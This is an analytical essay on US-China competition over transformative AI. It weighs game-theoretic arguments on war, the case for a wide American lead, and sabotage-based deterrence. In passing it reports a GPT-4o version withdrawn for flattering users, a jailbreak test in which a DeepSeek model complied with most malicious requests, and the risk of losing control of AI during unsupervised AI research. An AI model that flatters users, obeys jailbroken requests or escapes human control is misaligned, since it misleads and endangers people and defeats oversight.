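# Close rivalry in transformative AI: escalation, dominance and stability between the United States and China

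## What a close rival is, and why a shift in power can lead to war

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that could change economies and military power as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The United States and China lead the world in developing AI, and both have nuclear weapons. Many American officials and executives describe the two countries as being in a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build human-level AI. Strategists disagree about how such a race would affect the chance of war, and much of the disagreement is about the size of the gap between the two countries.

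Suppose one of two nuclear-armed states has AI that does most of the work in its research laboratories, and the other is six months behind. The leading government must decide how long to test each new system, and a six-month pause would erase its lead. The trailing government can hurry, steal, sabotage, bargain, or accept the outcome. Neither knows what next year's AI will be able to do. Such a small gap gives both sides reason to skimp on safety, and each may hope that one bold move will decide the rivalry. A five-year gap would leave more time for care, but the trailing state might conclude that it will soon be unable to refuse any of the leader's demands.

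In this debate, the *leader* is the state with the best AI, and the *follower* is the state behind it. A *near-peer* is a follower close enough, usually within months, that the leader cannot count on staying ahead. Many writers refer to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI at human level in most cognitive tasks, and *superintelligence*, meaning AI far above that level. *Escalation* is a move to a wider or more violent form of conflict, such as from spying to sabotage or from air strikes to nuclear weapons.

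*Strategic stability* is a condition in which no side gains by striking first in a crisis or by rushing to build new arms. During the Cold War it rested largely on second-strike forces, nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. "Stability" is often used more loosely. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses it to mean the absence of conflict between states. A wide lead could be stable in this looser sense, because the follower dares not fight, while still giving the follower strong reason to rush.

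### Decisive advantage, and how far ahead "ahead" is

The underlying fear is that AI might give one state a *decisive strategic advantage*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularized the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), used it to mean technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define it more politically as the ability to get one's preferred outcome across every lever of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They add that a state has such an advantage over a nuclear-armed rival only if it can reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to a level it would accept.

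A decisive advantage requires much more than owning a weapon nobody else has. In the online reading group on Bostrom's book that Katja Grace (2014) ran under the title *Superintelligence 7*, one reader proposed the American atomic monopoly after 1945 as an example of such an advantage. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of a huge territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might only have prompted it to send its armies across the rest of Europe. We can't test that claim, but the exchange shows that a country can have a technical monopoly without being able to dictate terms, even when the technology is the atomic bomb.

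In Bostrom's account, whether a front-runner would get that far depends on its lead over the next project and on the length of the *takeoff*, AI's progress from roughly human level to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier instalment of the reading group, reports that he calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. If the takeoff lasts a week and the follower is six months behind, the leader finishes before the follower begins. If the takeoff lasts thirty years, the same six-month lag never puts either state far ahead of the other. The lag matters much more when the takeoff lasts two years, because the leader is a quarter of the way through when the follower starts.

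*The polarity problem*, a draft paper on whether one AI system or several would end up holding power, presents this comparison as a natural starting point but too simple. The comparison has at least one obvious gap when the competitors are states. A leader might finish its takeoff in time and still lack the factories, weapons or resolve to turn better software into power over a country with nuclear missiles.

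The comparison also needs a measure of distance, and people easily confuse two of them. A *time lag* is how long the follower takes to reach the leader's present level. A *capability ratio* is how many times more capable the leader is now. If capability, on some agreed scale, multiplies by k every year and the follower takes the same path L years behind, then the follower is now where the leader was L years ago. The leader has since multiplied its capability by k^L, which is therefore the capability ratio.

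| Growth in capability per year | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 3.2 times | 10 times | 100 times |

So a six-month lag is a twofold gap in capability if capability grows fourfold a year, and a tenfold gap if it grows a hundredfold. A follower whose lag stays the same while progress speeds up falls further behind in capability, which matters more on a battlefield than the lag in months. The table does not show how much a tenfold lead in capability would raise the chance of winning a war, and no one knows how to calculate that.

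It also makes the large assumption that the follower stays on the same path at the same distance. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), a post correcting its author's earlier argument, explains how that assumption can fail. The earlier argument was that a lead of 30 years was plausibly enough to dominate a rival during the Industrial Revolution. A soft takeoff is roughly an industrial revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Leads of that size are fairly common in technology, and on this argument the leader would only need to keep its lead for a few years.

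Keeping the lead is the hard part. The post compares two projects to identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind when both reach full speed. The table shows this case, which holds when each project relies on its own secret discoveries. If nine-tenths of the leader's progress comes from ideas open to everyone, those ideas act like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance grows only a little, and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. By the formula, a leader that is twice as capable is six months ahead when capability grows fourfold a year. If shared discoveries raise everyone's growth to a hundredfold a year and the leader is still only twice as capable, its lead falls to about eight weeks.

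Which of these cases applies depends on how much of its progress the leader can keep to itself. Spying, leaks and published research all help the follower share in that progress. So does distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs, which can narrow a gap cheaply. AI that does AI research makes sharing less likely, because the leader's best ideas then come from a system the follower does not have. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports that believers in AI dominance expect this dynamic to mean that, past some threshold, any lead, however small, will keep growing. Their expectation and the argument from shared progress could each be right about a different stage of the same race.

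### Why states that would rather not fight sometimes do

A gap in capability is not by itself a reason for war. The political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the observation that war destroys things both sides want. Whatever the outcome of a war, the two states would have done better to agree on that outcome beforehand and keep the money and the lives. An explanation of war between rational governments therefore has to show why they failed to reach such an agreement, not just that one of them had something to gain.

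Fearon illustrates the point with two states dividing $100. They can split it peacefully, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. In general, if state A would win a war against state B with probability p, and the war would cost them a and b respectively, as shares of the prize, then both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − a and p + b. This *bargaining range* exists because war is costly, and it widens as the costs rise.

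Fearon finds two ways in which rational governments can still miss it. (He allows a third in principle, a prize that nobody can divide, but thinks that side payments and linked issues usually get around the difficulty.)

The less obvious danger of an AI race may be private information. A government knows things about its own forces that its rival does not, and it has a motive to exaggerate their strength. If both sides in the $100 case feel certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split gives both that much. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles. A satellite can photograph a data centre but not what the model inside is able to do, so two capable intelligence services could reach very different estimates of who is ahead.

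The other failure is the *commitment problem*, which can cause a war even when both governments agree on every fact. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. No court will enforce the promise, and once the state is strong it will want better terms. Its rival can foresee this and may prefer to fight while the odds are still tolerable. Such a war is *preventive*, because it is fought by a state that expects to be weaker later. A *preemptive* attack responds to an attack that the state thinks is imminent. Fearon illustrates preemption with two gunslingers in a town with no sheriff. Both would rather live in peace, but either could shoot the other in the back. He doubts that pure cases are common. Even in July 1914, European leaders with extreme views about the value of moving first did not reason that one side was bound to attack whatever diplomacy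 achieved.

On Fearon's account, a declining state may start a preventive war because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect to be invaded. German leaders in 1914 watched Russian military power grow. Russia might never have attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary, but a stronger Russia could have pressed harder in the Balkans, and Austria-Hungary would have had to give way. Russia might have liked to promise moderation in exchange for being left alone, but such a promise was so clearly unenforceable that there was little point in making it.

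Patell and Guest find that the same difficulty is acute with AI. How a government behaves today reveals little about how it will behave once AI has freed it from most outside constraints, and a penalty that seems heavy now may seem trivial to a country that has become many times richer. Officials are also replaced, and those who stay may want different things once dominance is within reach.

### A bargain that comes apart

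Suppose everything in dispute between the leader and the follower is worth 100 points, 10 today and 90 later, because most of what matters lies in the future. Each side loses 10 points in a war, and the winner takes everything from then on. The follower has a 50% chance of winning if it fights today, but only a 20% chance if it waits until the leader's AI matures.

Fighting now is worth 40 to the follower (half of 100, minus 10 lost by fighting), so the leader has to offer at least that much to keep the peace. It can hand over all of today's 10 points at once, but the other 90 come later, when the leader will have an 80% chance of winning a war over them. Fighting then would be worth 62 to the leader (80% of 90 is 72, minus 10). The follower can't trust a promise to settle for less than 62, because the leader would do better by breaking it. That leaves at most 28 of the later points for the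 follower. The most the leader can credibly offer is therefore 38 (10 plus 28), which is less than 40, so the follower attacks.

Both sides know all this, and both lose from the war. Each expects to get 40 points from it, 80 in total, while peace would have left 100 to share.

Now suppose the follower's later chance of winning is 30% instead of 20%. The leader's later option to fight is worth 53 (70% of 90, less 10), so it can credibly concede 37. Peace is then worth up to 47 to the follower, which is enough for a bargain. The follower can accept a large decline in its position peacefully, as long as its later chance of winning stays above about 22%.

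*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives the general rule behind this example. Bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after each side receives what it could get by fighting. In the example, the surplus is 20. The value of fighting to the leader rises from 40 today to 62 later, a shift of 22, so war follows. In the 30% case the shift is 13, so war can be avoided. Speed matters as much as size, because if the same loss of power comes in many small steps, the rising state can concede enough at each step to keep its rival from fighting.

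The figure of 47 is the most that the leader could credibly give, and it may choose to give less. In Fearon's own version of the model, the rising state sets the terms and later offers the follower only just enough to prevent a fight. With a later chance of 30%, the follower would then get 17 of the 90 points (30% of 90, less 10). Peace would be worth 27 in all, so the follower would attack. Under those rules, it keeps the peace only if its later chance stays above about 44%. Between 22% and 44%, peace depends largely on whether the leader can bind itself to share. Fearon notes that a rising state may even have reason to give away some of its new strength, and that the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory allowed its rivals matching gains, worked in this way.

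If each side would instead lose 50 from a war, as a crude stand-in for nuclear weapons, attacking today is worth 50 minus 50, or zero. The follower then has no reason to attack, however far its prospects fall, because peace in the model is never worth less than zero. Powell's version gives the same result. He finds that states that care enough about the future go to war whenever the fall in the chance of winning, multiplied by the share of value that survives a war, exceeds the share that the war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the value, a fall of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it destroys half, the fall would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible.

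Nuclear-armed states may still face preventive attack. Fearon measures the cost of war relative to the stakes. A government that expects its rival to use superintelligence to end its rule has far more at stake than one that expects to lose some markets, so the same war has a lower relative cost. Some attacks may also carry little risk for the attacker. If the victim of sabotage against a computing project cannot identify the culprit, or does not want to start a war over it, the cost to the attacker might be low enough that it again expects to gain from attacking. All the numbers in this calculation are also leaders' beliefs. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders expect of the technology, whether or not their expectations are sound. A follower that wrongly thinks its later chance is 20% behaves just like one that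 is right.

Either side can have this motive. If the leader is pulling away, the follower is the declining state. If the follower is catching up, the leader has a reason to act early, before it loses its advantage. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay on a forecast of rapid AI progress, uses the early nuclear age as an example. If Russia expected an American bomb the next year, it had a reason to wreck the project, and if the United States expected a Russian bomb, it had a reason to use its own first. The United States did not do so. Some wars fit this pattern, but states have also passed up many chances for preventive war.

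### Parity or preponderance

The debate over narrow and wide gaps in power is much older than AI. Rendall and colleagues trace the idea that uneven growth causes war back to Thucydides, the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. Twentieth-century scholars developed it into two theories that lead to opposite advice.

Power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski set out in 1958, holds that parity is dangerous. When one state is clearly strongest, weaker states do not dare to fight it, and it has little need to fight them. The risk comes when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the dominant state and each can hope to win. Balance-of-power theory, whose best-known modern proponent is Kenneth Waltz, holds that the danger comes from one state being much stronger than the rest. Nothing restrains such a state, and others arm or combine against it out of fear. Rough equality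 keeps the peace because nobody can expect an easy victory. Both camps recognise the *security dilemma*, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, and the other responds in kind. They disagree about which distribution of power makes it worst. Applied to AI, the first theory implies that the leader should stay far ahead, and the second implies that a close follower provides some safety.

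Fearon's model does not fully support either view. The width of his bargaining range is the sum of the two sides' costs and does not depend on p, the chance of winning. In the $100 case, if A's chance of victory rises from 50% to 80%, war is worth $60 to A and nothing to B, so A's peaceful share can lie anywhere from $60 to $100. The range has moved in A's favour but is still $40 wide. Neither equality nor dominance removes the deal that both sides would prefer to war. A fast shift from one to the other can remove it, and Slantchev's lecture *The Causes of War* (2005) accordingly treats power transition as another case that bargaining theory covers.

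Each older school still has some support. Organski's view fits the fact that two governments near parity can both sincerely believe they would win, which is hard when one is ten times stronger. In Waltz's favour, the weaker side's share of any deal may fall close to zero under preponderance, and the prospect of such a peace is what drives a preventive attack. A wide lead in AI might therefore be fairly calm once a state has it but very dangerous while the state is gaining it, and anyone who advocates a wide lead has to explain how the leader would survive that period.

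Writers on AI take three main positions on this question. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The free world must prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that the United States and its allies should reach superintelligence first with a clear lead, which would let them offer rivals a settlement from a position of strength and leave room for safety. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang reply in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would sabotage any bid for dominance before it succeeded. They propose a system of deterrence, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), based on that threat. Fearon, thirty years after his article on war, argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that AGI will leave nuclear-armed states as vulnerable to one another as before, so even a state with an enormous lead could not safely invade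 a nuclear-armed peer.

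## The case for a wide lead

Advocates of a wide lead see the danger in a rival close behind. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner called for the democracies to have a "healthy lead" of perhaps two years, arguing that a two-month lead would leave them no margin for safety.

Bill Drexel makes a similar recommendation in *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, but he worries less about time than about standards. He expects AI to force governments to decide how far to trust autonomous weapons, how closely to watch their citizens and whether to allow the genetic engineering of people, and he expects little cooperation from China on any of these questions. Two nearly equal powers would then undercut each other's standards, so he wants the United States to extend its advantage as far as it can.

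The most detailed recent version of this case is Anthropic's *2028* (2026). Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, expects transformative AI to exist by 2028 and describes two scenarios for that year. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the other, Chinese models trail by only a few months, China's economy and army adopt them quickly, and cheap Chinese systems spread through poorer countries. Anthropic estimated that the actual American lead in May 2026 was at least several months. If capability grows tenfold a year, a lead of 12 to 24 months would make American models 10 to 100 times as capable as Chinese ones.

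Anthropic thinks the longer lead may be possible if the United States closes the loopholes in its chip controls, stops Chinese companies from distilling American models, and promotes the export of American AI. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. American policy had been moving this way for some years. CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag* describes how Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected the older "sliding scale" policy of keeping adversaries several generations behind and argued for degrading their battlefield capabilities more broadly.

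Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to hold back, and all three measures would help its business. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* (2026) points out that Anthropic published the paper during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls. It also quotes critics who accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition. But Anthropic has refused since September 2025 to serve Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, which presumably costs it sales. Its commercial interest is a good reason to check which parts of its argument other sources support, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

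The case for a wide lead combines four claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that a leader with time to spare will spend some of it on safety. The second is that a follower with no hope of winning will stop taking risks. The third is that a strong leader can bargain for rules. The fourth is that if democracies stay ahead, no authoritarian state will be the first to hold a dangerous capability.

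### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner expects an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems do AI research themselves and progress runs many times faster than before. Researchers would have to learn to control systems smarter than they are while those systems kept changing. He thinks they might need to pause for six months during this period, or move a large share of their computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe, which he calls cashing in part of the lead. A six-month pause would put a developer with a two-month lead four months behind, while one with a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead.

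How much of its lead the leader loses by pausing depends on how the follower makes progress. If the follower relies on its own research, the leader loses a month of lead for every month it pauses. With capability growing tenfold a year, a six-month pause would cut a 12-month lead to six months and the capability gap from tenfold to threefold. But Anthropic attributes much of the Chinese laboratories' success in keeping up to distillation and to their use of American models in their own research. If that is right, a leader that also stopped releasing models would leave the follower less to copy, and would lose less than a month of lead for each month it paused.

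Anthropic expects that without a wide lead, companies on both sides will release models faster and skip prudent tests, and governments will avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, offers independent support for the prediction about companies. He writes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that companies sometimes used to hold finished models back for many months. By 2025 they typically reported outside testing that lasted a few days to a few weeks. Better procedures may account for some of the change, but Brundage doubts they explain all of it, because companies kept releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found. OpenAI, for example, had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards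 if others do.

This evidence is also a problem for the wide-lead argument, because Brundage is describing competition between companies, and the faulty products he names are American. A long lead over China would not reduce that competition. Even in Anthropic's favourable scenario, a small number of American laboratories share the frontier. A company two years ahead of Beijing and six weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor would still be in a close race. Aschenbrenner's solution is a national project led by the government, which would leave the decision to pause to fewer people, though they would still have to want to pause.

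The case for a wide lead assumes that the leading country would give up some of its lead to develop AI more carefully. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, as Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes* reports. A wide lead is supposed to make both possible, but the evidence from Washington so far is discouraging. Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report.

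An advocate can answer that the American lead in 2026 was too short to allow a delay, and that a president with a two-year lead would be more willing to wait. That's possible but untested, and a government that measures success by its distance from China may never feel that its lead is enough. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is also unconvinced that a large American lead makes AI safer. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a 2026 issue of his ChinAI newsletter, he cites a formal model by Armstrong and colleagues in which extra competitors sometimes lower the danger, and asks researchers to examine the link more closely. A wide lead does give a country the option of waiting, which a leader two months ahead hardly has.

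### Why a distant follower might stop gambling

Suppose a Chinese laboratory can save three months by skipping its safety tests. If it is two months behind, skipping them puts it in front, but if it is two years behind, it will still trail by 21 months and will have an untested system. Skipping tests makes sense only when it might change who wins, so a follower that is far enough behind has less reason to do it.

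Theft is different because, if it succeeds, it can close most of the gap at once. Aschenbrenner thinks that someone could convey the key algorithmic ideas in a one-hour call, and that if China stole a finished model, it could start its own intelligence explosion and run it with less caution. Brundage cites RAND Corporation research that found the leading companies were years away from reliable defences against sophisticated state attackers. Unless that changes, a wide lead makes theft more attractive because there is more to steal, even though it discourages another kind of gamble.

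The argument also depends on the follower knowing that it has lost. Aschenbrenner expects China to negotiate once it is clear that the United States will win. Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line and describes an ongoing contest for advantage. It warns that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster. In such a contest, a follower two years behind in models still has much to gain by competing and may never have to give up.

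If Aschenbrenner is right and there is something like a finish line, the follower's strongest reason to act comes just before the leader crosses it. He expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous", at least early on, and he mentions last-ditch military attempts to sabotage the leader. His case therefore depends on the follower having no hope of winning and not being terrified of losing. To reduce that fear, he proposes offering the follower a settlement it can accept.

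### Bargaining for rules from strength

The settlement would promise China non-interference in its affairs and a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. Aschenbrenner does not want to negotiate this between equals, because he thinks such an agreement would be too easy to break. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. But if a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, a country could win by cheating for that long. A country with a wide lead could discover the cheating late and still be ahead.

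American officials already describe their dealings with Beijing in these terms. In May 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two governments could talk about AI "because we are in the lead", and that he doubted they would be talking if China were as far ahead, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the plan was to write American practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world". In September, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) described a proposed system for flagging AI incidents that threaten national security, and Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on it that month. By November Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before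 release.

These steps are real but small, and they are weak evidence in favor of a *wide* lead. The two governments took them when the gap was probably only months. Both also had a reason to act regardless of who was ahead, since neither wants criminals or terrorists to get the most powerful models, and Bessent named preventing this as a purpose of the talks. A longer lead might get China to agree to more, or it might make China less willing to sign rules written by someone else.

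Advocates of a lead disagree about how much bargaining to expect. Anthropic thinks the prospects for useful talks are best when the United States has a large advantage. Drexel rates the chance of cooperation on catastrophic risks as medium to low, and on surveillance and state power as negligible. He thinks China's poor safety culture is probably the largest source of catastrophic risk, and that spreading American AI around the world may do more about it than a limited treaty would. He therefore sees a lead mostly as a substitute for agreement. The incident channel is slightly more cooperation than he led readers to expect, but it isn't the kind of settlement Aschenbrenner has in mind.

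Aschenbrenner's precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which the United States secured by offering other countries help with peaceful nuclear energy and backed with military power. The dates fit his argument badly. In 1946, when it had the only atomic bombs, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, when both superpowers had thousands of warheads and a shared interest in keeping other countries from getting them. Nuclear history shows strong states setting rules for weak ones, but it contains no case of a leader using its monopoly to make its main rival accept its terms.

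Fearon's commitment problem also arises here, because China would have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that could soon break it with little consequence. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to make the offer once its victory is clear, when the promise would be hardest to enforce. Sharing some of the benefits before the gap opened would make the offer more believable, but it would also give up some of the lead.

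The measures that build the lead may also damage the talks. Ding argues that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, especially if the two countries one day want to verify compliance with an AI agreement through devices built into the chips. He accepts that the controls might still be worthwhile, and his main objection is that Anthropic doesn't mention this drawback.

### Who holds a dangerous capability first

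Anthropic cites its model Claude Mythos Preview as an example of why it matters who develops powerful AI first. The model, released to selected partners in April 2026, can find software flaws and chain them into an attack. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the company argues, the Chinese government would have had first access to it and could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. Instead, Firefox's developers had it, and in a month they fixed more security bugs than in all of 2025.

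A lead gives defenders this kind of head start even if the follower never gives up or signs an agreement. It also gives them time to prepare for the follower's own models, which may have weaker safeguards. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with a common *jailbreak*, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese companies also often publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download them and remove any safeguards. Anthropic cites these figures to support its warning about a neck-and-neck race, but they don't show that the race caused the weak safeguards.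 Whatever the cause, defenders could benefit from having more time before Chinese models reach the same capability.

Ding partly concedes the point about first access, since Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might oblige a laboratory to tell the government what a model like Mythos had found. But it is unclear who the rules apply to and how serious a flaw must be before it has to be reported, and he cites a study that casts doubt on whether the responsible ministry could handle all the reports. He also questions whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, because the work on Firefox showed that many of Mozilla's systems were already fairly well hardened.

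His larger objection is to Anthropic's claim that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding says the source for this claim is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where armies have cut the cycle of developing and testing weapons to weeks, and that people have overhyped AI's role in drones there. From his historical work he concludes that general-purpose technologies such as electricity take decades to change armies. Even software companies have to reorganise themselves to use AI well. He describes an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand, and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up what the AI had produced.

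The value of a two-year lead depends heavily on how quickly armies can put new models to use. If they need only two months, a country two years ahead has each new weapon for about two years before its rival does. If they need 20 years, a two-year lead is a small part of that time, and the country that reorganises faster may well overtake the one that invented the model. Firefox is evidence that uptake can take weeks when the work is entirely in software. Drones, ships and command systems also need factories, training and new doctrine, so Ding's history looks more relevant to them. Anthropic's example therefore deserves more confidence than its general claim about the military balance.

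Ding also mocks the deadline. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and now the date given was 2028. Ding says he has heard since 2017 that AGI is two years away. The complaint about 2028 seems a bit unfair, because Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by then, which is compatible with the earlier forecast. But Ding makes a serious point about policy. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, China has time to build its own chip industry in response to the controls, and the United States will have traded a lasting source of influence for a temporary advantage. One reader of the newsletter objected that Ding gives a single sentence to the possibility that AI will speed up its own development, although both the deadline and the speed of adoption could depend on it. Ding's answer, in effect, is that organisations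 will still be slow to adopt AI, however clever it is.

### Whether the leader could be trusted

If the democratic leader gets first use, it may use it for offensive cyber operations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for such operations, presumably against China and Iran. China would then be in the position that Anthropic fears for the United States, facing a rival that got first use.

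Anthropic's own reasoning about repression raises a similar worry at home. Anthropic argues that authoritarian rulers have always depended on people for surveillance and arrests, and that powerful AI could free them from that dependence. An elected president with an automated army would likewise no longer need soldiers willing to obey. Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are, so he trusts in error correction, experiment and competition. A country that nobody could challenge would face less competition.

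Fearon goes further in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. He writes that if AI conferred the godlike powers some people imagine, no accountability mechanism would be secure enough for citizens to trust even their own government with them, and racing for them would make little sense. He doesn't expect AI to confer such powers, but his argument is a problem for anyone who does and who wants their own side to have them.

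Amodei's reply, written in January 2026, is that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. With autonomous weapons, his main fear is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", meaning that a government could use force with the agreement of too few people. The principle is sensible, but it relies on courts, legislatures and voters to enforce it against a government that AI has made much stronger, and it doesn't protect people in other countries, who have no vote. The advocates can still answer that somebody will probably be first, and that they would rather it were a government that can lose an election. That is a reason to prefer an American monopoly to a Chinese one, but it doesn't show that an American monopoly would be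 safe.

### Moving fast to get out of the fog

The political scientist Sarah Kreps gives a different reason for speed in her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. She argues that the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments don't know what their rivals can do, what they intend or where they would draw a line. Governments assume the worst, arm in response, and may think that striking early is safer than waiting. This is worse because a rival's AI is hard to measure from outside. The longer the period lasts, the more chances there are for a mistake, so a faster passage to AGI could make war less likely.

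Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. She imagines it as a forecasting tool that could show leaders how a blockade or sanctions might unfold and how the other side would probably interpret them. Rival governments would keep their own systems but could agree on common ways of testing them. If their forecasts roughly matched, each would be less likely to misread the other.

Kreps's argument supports only part of the case for a wide lead. She assumes moderate openness, in which governments can see one another's test results and the scale of their training runs. Aschenbrenner instead wants laboratories locked down so that China cannot steal the lead. A secret project that runs far ahead would add to the uncertainty that Kreps wants to reduce. Her historical example is also a problem for those who favour dominance, because the crises she cites over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962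 all happened while the United States had either a nuclear monopoly or a large nuclear advantage.

Brundage takes the other side in the same volume. He thinks speed is itself the danger, because nobody yet knows how to control advanced AI reliably and competition leaves less time to learn. The two also disagree about how long the uncertainty will last. Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which would make the uncertain period a long one. Brundage predicted in 2025 that computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. On that timetable the period is already short, and hurrying would save a few months but remove much of the time for testing. Models such as Mythos Preview fit his timetable better than hers.

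A fast race also might not produce the openness that Kreps's argument depends on. She admits that a government that discloses its progress while its rival hides its own could be at a disadvantage, and hopes that both will open up in small steps that the other can check. Brundage thinks competition encourages suspicion. He argues that the Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and contact between the two militaries, whereas the balance in AI could shift within weeks. A government that believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might then feel it had to strike first, even on incomplete information.

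## The case that a bid for dominance invites sabotage

A government that fears for its nuclear deterrent can, short of launching missiles, try to cripple the AI project that threatens it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is built around that possibility. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when they wrote it. They want the United States to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to stay competitive with China, but they rely mainly on deterrence to prevent a catastrophe. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), each government expects the others to sabotage any attempt to dominate them through AI, so none should try.

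Advocates of a wide lead mostly fear a rival that is too close. Hendrycks and his co-authors think trying to pull away is itself dangerous, because the rival would see the attempt while there was still time to sabotage it.

### Why a rival would not wait

Suppose China learns that an American project is close to superintelligence. The Americans might lose control of it, which could harm everyone, including China, or they might keep control and use it to subdue China. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that both outcomes threaten the trailing state's survival, so that state need not work out which is more likely before deciding to act. They compare a state that alone possesses superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

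Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect such an advantage to come less from any one weapon, such as missile defences, drones or cyberweapons, than from the speed at which the leader could invent and field new ones. They expect the gap to open during an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research that runs without people, unlike today's AI, which helps human researchers. A country that entered a recursion only months ahead could come out far in front. Because humans would supervise little of the work, the risk of losing control would also be high, which would give even the leader's allies reason to object.

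American promises would not help much, because of Fearon's commitment problem. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that the United States could get around this by writing into its AI's specification that the system must never help overthrow a foreign government and must block any successor that lacks the same rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict constraint, and Beijing would also need a way to verify that the rule was there. Delaney adds that a dominant United States might leave China alone because a confrontation would not be worth it. Few governments would want to stake their survival on that possibility.

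### Why data centres are easy to threaten

A frontier AI project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the data centres are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The leader could fix some of these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money it would rather put into research.

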